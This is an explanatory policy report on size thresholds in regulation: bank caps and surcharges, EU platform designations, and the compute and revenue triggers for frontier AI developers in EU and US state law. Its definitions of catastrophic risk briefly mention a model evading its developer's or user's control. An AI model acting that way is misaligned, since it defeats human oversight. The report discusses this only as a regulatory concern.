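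The exception for failing banks also helped. On 1 May 2023, JPMorgan bought almost all the assets of First Republic, whose collapse Fortune (2023) described as the second-largest bank failure in American history. The reason for the exception is that in a panic, only the largest banks may be able to take over a big failing competitor at once. But it also lets those banks grow during a crisis, when people most fear banks that are too big to fail.

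Treating growth by takeover differently from growth by attracting customers makes sense if the aim is to protect competition. A bank that attracts customers has offered them something they prefer, and they can leave, whereas a takeover removes a competitor and brings in customers who never chose the buyer. If the aim is to avoid rescues, the distinction is much harder to defend, because a bank with $1,900 billion in deposits is about as dangerous to everyone else whether it attracted those deposits or acquired them through takeovers.

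The limits also leave smaller banks free to merge, and Davies (2026) argues in *JPMorgan and BofA Need to Make Room at Top Table* that more of them should. The three largest banks hold over 30 per cent of household deposits, though the country has more than 4,000 banks. Davies thinks that fears of creating more banks that are too big to fail are largely overblown, and that mergers below the limit could help to check the banks above it.

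### Extra capital for the largest banks

Regulators also require large banks to fund more of their business with shareholders' money. Under international rules, regulators score each bank in five categories: its size, its links with other financial companies, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. In each category, a bank gets roughly one point for every hundredth of a per cent of the world total that it accounts for, and its final score is the average of the five.

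A bank with 130 points has to hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent at 230 points, 2 per cent at 330 and 2.5 per cent at 430. Regulators set a rate of 3.5 per cent for banks with 530 points or more to discourage any bank from growing that large. If a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets went from 320 points to 340, it would need another $5 billion in capital.

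The list published in November 2025 included 29 banks. JPMorgan was the only one with a surcharge of 2.5 per cent. American regulators also calculate a score by a second method, which considers how much a bank relies on short-term borrowing, and apply whichever surcharge is higher. JPMorgan's surcharge under the American rules was 4.5 per cent from October 2025.

These surcharges are triggers, since no score makes a bank illegal. They resemble Florida's licence fees, which also rose in steps and let chains expand if they paid. Unlike the limits on acquisitions, they apply regardless of how a bank grew. They also reduce the harm directly, because a bank with more capital can lose more before it needs a rescue.

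### Gatekeepers and very large platforms in the EU

The European Union has two laws that use size to pick out online services. The Digital Markets Act is about economic power. It covers "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses have to go through to reach their customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is one if it passes three tests:

- It had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
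- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It reached both of those user numbers in each of the past three years.

The first test measures the company's resources. The second is a proxy for its power over others, since ten thousand businesses that sell through one app store may have no alternative to it. The third test leaves out companies whose success may be brief.

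A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of competitors or stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent if it repeatedly breaks the rules. By the end of 2025, the Commission had named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

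Meeting the numerical thresholds creates only a presumption that a service is an important gateway. In 2023, Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser all met the thresholds, but the Commission accepted that these services were not important gateways. The next year it added Apple's iPad operating system to the regulated services, even though it had too few users to meet the thresholds, because so many businesses depended on it. Such exceptions correct some of the errors that fixed thresholds would cause, but they also lead to long arguments between the Commission and companies with strong legal teams.

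The second law, the Digital Services Act, concerns services' effects on the public. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They have to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors or elections. An outside auditor checks them every year, and approved researchers can access their data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

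On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act for reaching the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox, and gave all three services until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* puts the number of designated services at 28. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform, had 46.6 million. The Commission can end a service's designation if it stays below the threshold for a whole year.

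Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Services Act before ChatGPT existed, so the European Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an older category, the search engine. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say they proposed this route in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. They add that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. People who ask it for advice on their health or marriage without searching the web don't count towards the total, although it may influence them more. A chatbot with the same audience but no web search might therefore fall outside this category.

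The designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, which requires a separate decision under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had not named any chatbot under that Act by the end of 2025. Chatbots can even benefit from the Act. In July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors, and chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it, according to Search Engine Journal. A chatbot can therefore be large enough to need supervision under one law while qualifying for help as a challenger under the other.

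### Is bigness itself a problem?

None of these rules simply limits a company's size, as the old state caps tried to do. Brandeis thought states were still entitled to set such caps. He argued that if states could limit the weight of lorries and the height of buildings, they could also limit the size of companies.

Brandeis drew his evidence from research on who controlled American industry. About 200 companies outside banking, each with assets of more than $90 million, controlled roughly a quarter of the nation's wealth. Some 2,000 directors nominally ran these companies, but a few hundred people actually controlled them. Shareholders had become too numerous and scattered to restrain managers. Brandeis feared that such companies could dominate the state and that chain stores were turning independent shopkeepers into clerks. Five of the chains that challenged Florida's law together had 19,718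 shops nationwide.

The legal scholar Tim Wu revived this view in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). He argues that concentrated economic power turns into political power, and that regulators who looked only at prices let technology companies buy their future competitors. By his count, Facebook had made 67 unchallenged acquisitions and Amazon 91. His best historical case is the government's 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T, which he credits with opening the way for new industries, including internet providers. Cheaper electronics would have helped those industries anyway, so it is hard to say how much the breakup contributed.

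Economists have also found signs that large firms' market power has grown. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that American firms charged 21 per cent more than their marginal costs in 1980 and 61 per cent more in 2016. Critics reply that this measure leaves out much of firms' spending on marketing and management, and that including it makes the rise far smaller. Much of the increase came from customers moving to firms with high markups, which may have offered better products.

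Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law should have only one goal, which he called consumer welfare. He criticised a 1966 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled against a merger between two grocery chains in Los Angeles. The chains together had only 7.5 per cent of the city's grocery sales, but the judges worried that the number of independent grocers was falling. Bork thought such decisions protected inefficient shops and harmed their customers.

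Bork's idea of consumer welfare included the gains of a company's owners. Suppose several firms sell 100 units of a product at $10 each, the same as it costs to make each one. They merge, cut the cost to $9 and raise the price to $11, and buyers take only 90 units. The owners gain 90 × $2 = $180. Buyers lose $95, of which $90 is the extra they pay and about $5 is the net benefit they would have had from the 10 units they no longer buy. Bork would approve of this merger because the total gain is $85. American regulators today would probably oppose it, since they usually ask whether buyers will be worse off.

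Research on Walmart supports Bork on the question that divided the judges in *Liggett*. Emek Basker found in *Selling a Cheaper Mousetrap* (2005) that when a Walmart opened in a city, the prices of many everyday products there fell by 1.5 to 3 per cent at first and by 7 to 13 per cent in the long run. But Walmart also did harm of the kind that Brandeis had in mind. Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella estimated in *The Effects of Wal-Mart on Local Labor Markets* (2008) that a new store reduced retail employment in its county by about 2.7 per cent. A rule based only on prices would take account of the gain to shoppers but not the loss to some shop workers.

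Robert Atkinson and Michael Lind go further than Bork in *Big Is Beautiful* (2018). They argue that large firms are on average more productive than small ones, pay better and do more research, and that governments should stop favouring small business. The McKinsey Global Institute's *A Tale of Two Mexicos* (2014) found that in Mexico between 1999 and 2009, productivity rose by 5.8 per cent a year in large modern firms and fell by 6.5 per cent a year in small traditional ones. But good firms tend to grow, so size may be a result of productivity as much as a cause of it. If so, the figures are a strong argument for letting a successful company expand, but only a weak one for letting it buy its competitors.

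Productivity figures also cannot show whether large companies will dominate the state, as some people fear. Atkinson and Lind reply that small firms have plenty of political power too, and the Florida law is a good example. Independent shopkeepers had far less money than the chains, but there were many of them in every town, and the legislature took their side. American car dealers have similarly persuaded many states to forbid manufacturers to sell directly to drivers. Breaking up a large company may therefore leave an industry with as much influence over legislators as before, though no single executive would control that influence.

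## How do the thresholds for AI models and their developers work?

Banking law measures deposits and liabilities, and the rules for online platforms count users, but AI law mostly measures training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. Crossing any of these thresholds triggers a requirement for the developer to do more to find and reduce the dangers. The three states also consider a developer's revenue and reserve their heaviest duties for large companies.

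The American federal government set an earlier threshold in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell it about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, much as the Seveso rules set a lower one for phosgene than for chlorine. President Donald Trump had rescinded the order by the time Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025.

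### The EU's presumption at 10<sup>25</sup>

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

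If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce the risks it creates, including risks to safety and fundamental rights and the risk that people lose control of it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

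The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has similar powers under the Digital Markets Act.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can therefore begin before training has finished. Developers must also include their compute estimate and explain how they made it.

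Companies that adapt someone else's model usually don't have these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an adapter counts as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the adapter would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so an adaptation that uses little compute can still make a model much more dangerous.

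The EU chose 10<sup>25</sup> to single out the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a secondary rule that does not reopen the whole law.

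LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July text still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

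Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch the leading models, the threshold has to rise as they improve, or officials will spend their time on models that are no longer unusual. If the aim is to catch any model that could do serious harm, a model that seemed worth watching in 2023 did not become safer when others overtook it. Better defences may have reduced the risk since then, but somebody would have to check. Frequent changes would also make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

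### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, or "foundation model", trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

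New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions. All three laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

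In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report stating the intended uses of each new frontier model and any restrictions on it when the model is released. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a danger.

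Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and make decisions about releasing them. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. The last duty matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

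The laws differ mainly in their dates and in how the states check on developers:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
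| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The starting dates for California and New York come from ZwillGen, a law firm, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, which also reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend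 on the audit's result.

From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. This resembles a permit, but the state does not have to judge whether the model is safe, because the statement covers facts such as the company's names, addresses and main owners. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes these developers pay for the office that supervises them, a new part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks.

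In California and New York, the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that had a frontier model and concealed a fatal accident would break the law but would not face these penalties.

Legislators narrowed the California and New York laws before they took effect. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030. The first version of New York's law covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's output to give them similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York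 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. New York's current definitions contain no clause on distilled models.

The switch from spending to revenue matters most for new companies. A start-up with no revenue that had spent $500 million on training would have been a large developer under New York's original spending test, but not under the revenue test that replaced it.

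Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues proposed much the same criteria. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. California's threshold is therefore more predictable than the EU's, and probably slower to change. Legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

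### Why legislators chose training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones.

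A developer decides how much compute to use before training begins, so it knows early which rules will apply. If each chip in a data centre performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 10,000 chips take 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so no developer reaches these totals by accident. Training on this scale is also so expensive that a compute threshold leaves out almost all universities and small firms without any special exemption.

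Compute was also a fair guide to what a model could do, since developers had found for years that models trained with more of it made fewer errors. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research shows catastrophic risk to be especially likely above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure, which most of its supporters regarded as a rough proxy for the generation of models that would follow OpenAI's GPT-4. Critics expected the bill to cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added a second condition, that the training compute had cost at least $100 million.

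### Reinforcement learning and time to think

When legislators first considered compute thresholds, about 99 per cent of a model's training compute went into pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning changed this balance. In one common form, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both.

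OpenAI has not published the training compute for these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small ones probably did not exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages of training used 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute, and they expected that share to rise.

The state laws count operations used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but one operation can now add much more ability than another. If 10<sup>24</sup> operations of reinforcement learning improve a model more than 10<sup>25</sup> of pretraining, the total is a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

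Compute at the time of use creates a bigger gap, because the law doesn't count it. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they generate more reasoning before answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. An answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, and one with 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't, although the model and its training compute are the same. A billion of the longer answers would use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the EU's threshold for training compute.

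Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in 2024 that this kind of reasoning was like making models 100,000 times more efficient. He was describing his own company's product, and the gain is surely much smaller for many tasks. But even a 100-fold gain would let a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP compete on some tasks with one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can also have hundreds of copies of a small model work on different parts of a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that these copies together are less dangerous than one large model just because the small model took less compute to train.

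Deciding what counts toward the total is also becoming harder. Suppose a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. The finished model took 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer wasted another 10<sup>25</sup> on the part that failed. Counting the wasted operations brings the total to 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> and makes the model a frontier model in all three states, while excluding them leaves it outside all three laws. Similar questions arise when another model writes training material, when a model keeps learning after release, and when a larger AI system produced the model's efficient design. These questions can be answered, but officials in different states may answer them differently even though their laws use the same words, and developers near a threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps them below it.

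### The defence of compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), acknowledge that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that it should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to determine what precautions a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

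Suppose 12 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 40 models are above the threshold, including 10 of the dangerous ones. Regulators can find those 10 by testing 40 models instead of 1,000. The developers of the other 30, which are harmless, lose some time and money. The two dangerous models below the threshold are never tested, so regulators miss them however good the tests are.

The defence therefore works well against the complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models, but poorly against the concern that they miss small, capable ones. The EU can still designate the two models the filter missed, if somebody notices them. In the three states, these laws don't cover a developer whose models all stay below 10<sup>26</sup>, whatever those models can do.

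A first filter also needs a second stage. Under the state laws, large developers largely run that stage themselves, since each defines the level at which it considers a capability dangerous. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and has working internal controls, but the law does not require them to judge whether the developer set its danger level correctly.

Legislators could base the duties directly on dangerous capabilities instead of on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties may emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to test for them. A company that tested its model and found that it could design a virus would acquire legal duties that a competitor could avoid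 by not testing. Under a compute threshold, testing does not affect whether the law applies.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the rules mainly on the company that builds the models (entity-based regulation) rather than on the models themselves (model-based regulation). Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing the proposal, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar at Yale.

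Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with pharmaceuticals and banking. A drug takes years to develop and doesn't change afterwards, so it makes sense to approve each drug separately. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in the bank's own procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates banks largely as organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because they keep modifying their models and combining them with other software.

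Some dangers also arise from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems. Or it might own a very capable model that knows little about dangerous viruses and a weaker one that knows a great deal, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. A rule that treats each model separately would miss these dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for auditors to examine whole companies, since a model can cause harm even if it is never released. Ball and Ramakrishnan also contributed to that paper, so its support is not entirely independent.

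Their sample trigger covers anyone who "spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend" that much in the current one, on research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. They offer the wording and amount only as an illustration. They also leave open which requirements should apply, from a duty to publish safety information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

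One practical advantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that regulators would no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models all the time, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to say how large a change makes a model new. Under their approach, a covered company could report on everything it has built at fixed intervals, and also whenever it made a decision that seriously increased the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

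A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and employment law by treating related firms as one, and the state laws already add up the revenue of affiliates. A sudden split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

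Accounting disputes are harder to avoid. A company that bought $3 billion of chips and used them both for research and to answer customers' questions would have to decide how much of the cost was research. Accountants have more experience dividing costs this way than regulators have counting FLOP, but outsiders can't see a private company's research spending any more easily than its training compute.

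The state laws combine the two approaches. They apply to developers that train a model with compute above a threshold, but many of the duties concern the company as a whole, including its internal governance and cybersecurity. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, Ball and Ramakrishnan called this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step that would still have some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

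### Anthropic's combined test

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to developers that meet two criteria:

- They develop models that require more than 10<sup>25</sup> training FLOP.
- They earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

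The first criterion uses the EU's number, so it would cover models trained with a tenth of the compute that the state laws require. The second counts only revenue from AI, unlike the states' revenue test. A carmaker with sales of $50 billion and a small AI laboratory would be a large frontier developer in California once it trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Anthropic's rule would not cover it unless its AI business or its AI research were also large. The spending alternative would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which the state laws treat as small.

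Under Anthropic's proposal, covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of it. Anthropic also describes ways for a government agency to stop the release of unsafe models. These would go well beyond what the three states require and come closer to the proposals to cap capability. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may in time need less training compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

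### Four invented developers

The rules produce quite different results for the same companies. Suppose four developers operate in the EU and all three states, earn all their revenue from AI, and do all their research on general-purpose models. Each developer's compute figure is for the largest model it has trained.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
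| Annual revenue | $2 billion | $50 million | $900 million | $600 million |
| Annual research spending | $5 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates the model | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Yes, but with the lighter duties | No | No |
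| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only Alder is covered by every rule. Dogwood's coverage depends largely on whether the compute threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. The company meets both Anthropic's revenue test and the states', but its model used too little compute to fall under the states' rules. If the Commission raised the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, Dogwood's model would also no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, but Birch's still would.

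Birch is the small firm with a potentially dangerous model. It used two-thirds as much compute as Alder to train the model, yet neither Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger nor Anthropic's would apply. The states require Birch to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but they don't require a safety framework or an audit. Birch would have been a large developer under New York's original test if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the model. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost at least €200 million at the prices the Commission estimated in 2024, so few companies of Birch's size could have afforded one then, though more will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

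The main argument for treating Birch lightly is cost. If audits and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 0.25 per cent of Alder's revenue and 10 per cent of Birch's, so strict rules could leave only companies that are already large in the market. But a virus designed with Birch's model would kill as many people as one designed with Alder's, and Birch may have fewer staff to notice the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for that situation. They think strict controls on owning and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour investing heavily in protecting essential services.

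Cedar, by contrast, spends $1.5 billion a year on research without training any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It may be inefficient, or it may have hundreds of small models that think for a long time and work together. Neither a compute threshold nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger can distinguish between these possibilities, but the trigger would give the regulator a reason to find out.

Anthropic's proposal covers neither Birch nor Cedar because a developer has to meet both criteria. Since each criterion is imperfect, requiring both spares more harmless companies but also exempts any dangerous company that doesn't meet both. If the proposal required only one, it would cover all four developers, along with any company that earned $500 million from narrow AI products, such as software that sorts parcels. Legislators could accept this wider coverage if the first duties were light, such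 as registering and answering a regulator's questions, and heavier duties followed only where the answers gave cause for concern.

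## How do firms behave near a regulatory threshold?

Real companies often know where a threshold is long before they reach it, and some, unlike Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, change their plans to stay below it. Economists have studied this most closely among French manufacturers and American banks.

### French firms with 49 employees

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of a set of labour laws. At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll. It also had to share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry details of every employment contract each month. Dismissing ten or more people at once became much more expensive.

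The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases. Among French manufacturers, it was roughly proportional to size<sup>−1.8</sup>, which implies about 4 per cent fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. But the number fell sharply at 50, with more firms than the formula predicts at 46 to 49 employees and fewer at 50 to 58. Above 58 employees, the curve returned to its earlier slope, but at a lower level.

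This gap can be used to estimate the cost of the rules. A firm that would otherwise have had 52 employees loses little profit by stopping at 49, so it stops, while one that would have had 200 would lose a lot, so it grows and accepts the duties. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the two choices are equally profitable for a firm that would have about 59 employees. For that firm, the extra profit from growing must equal the cost of the duties, which their model put at €13,863 a year. In company accounts, the difference in profit between firms of 49 and 59 employees was similar, at €13,521 after allowing for the cost of capital.

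The lower curve above the gap shows that larger firms also employed fewer people than they otherwise would have. From this, Garicano and colleagues inferred that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on wages. The immediate cost of hiring the fiftieth employee was only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, so even a fairly small increase in cost can stop firms from growing.

The estimate of 2.3 per cent depends on how quickly managers become less effective as their firms grow. Other assumptions about this gave figures from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent. The study's estimate of the total loss is 3.4 per cent of France's GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Both totals treat compliance spending as wasted. Wages were no lower just above the threshold, which suggests that workers did not value the protections enough to accept less pay for them. But the totals leave out benefits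 to other people, such as lower public spending on treating injuries.

Some firms might have stayed small only on paper, by hiding workers or splitting in two. Hidden workers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because annual hours per employee rose by about 3.6 per cent just below the threshold and investment per employee also rose, and firms had no reason to falsify those figures. Some owners may have split their businesses, because the gap was less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues counted each group of companies as a single firm. But the gap also appeared among independent firms with no sister companies.

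### American banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave American banks similar reasons to stay small. At $10 billion in assets, a bank faced annual stress tests, examinations by the consumer finance regulator and a limit on the fees it earned from card payments, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Stricter rules began at $50 billion. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (2018), Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks just below these thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks.

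*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) inferred the cost of the rules from the excess number of banks just below each threshold. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the estimate is $4.16 million a year, about 0.52 per cent of profits or the cost of 52 more compliance officers. Most surveys had produced much higher estimates. Banks have an interest in exaggerating the cost when surveyed, whereas a bank that slows its growth gives up profit. But the method can underestimate the cost if banks find it hard to control their size.

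In 2019, regulators replaced the single large step in bank rules at $50 billion with smaller ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared banks' sizes before and after. Under the old rules, about three-quarters of the quarterly size figures between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. After the change, that cluster shrank and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

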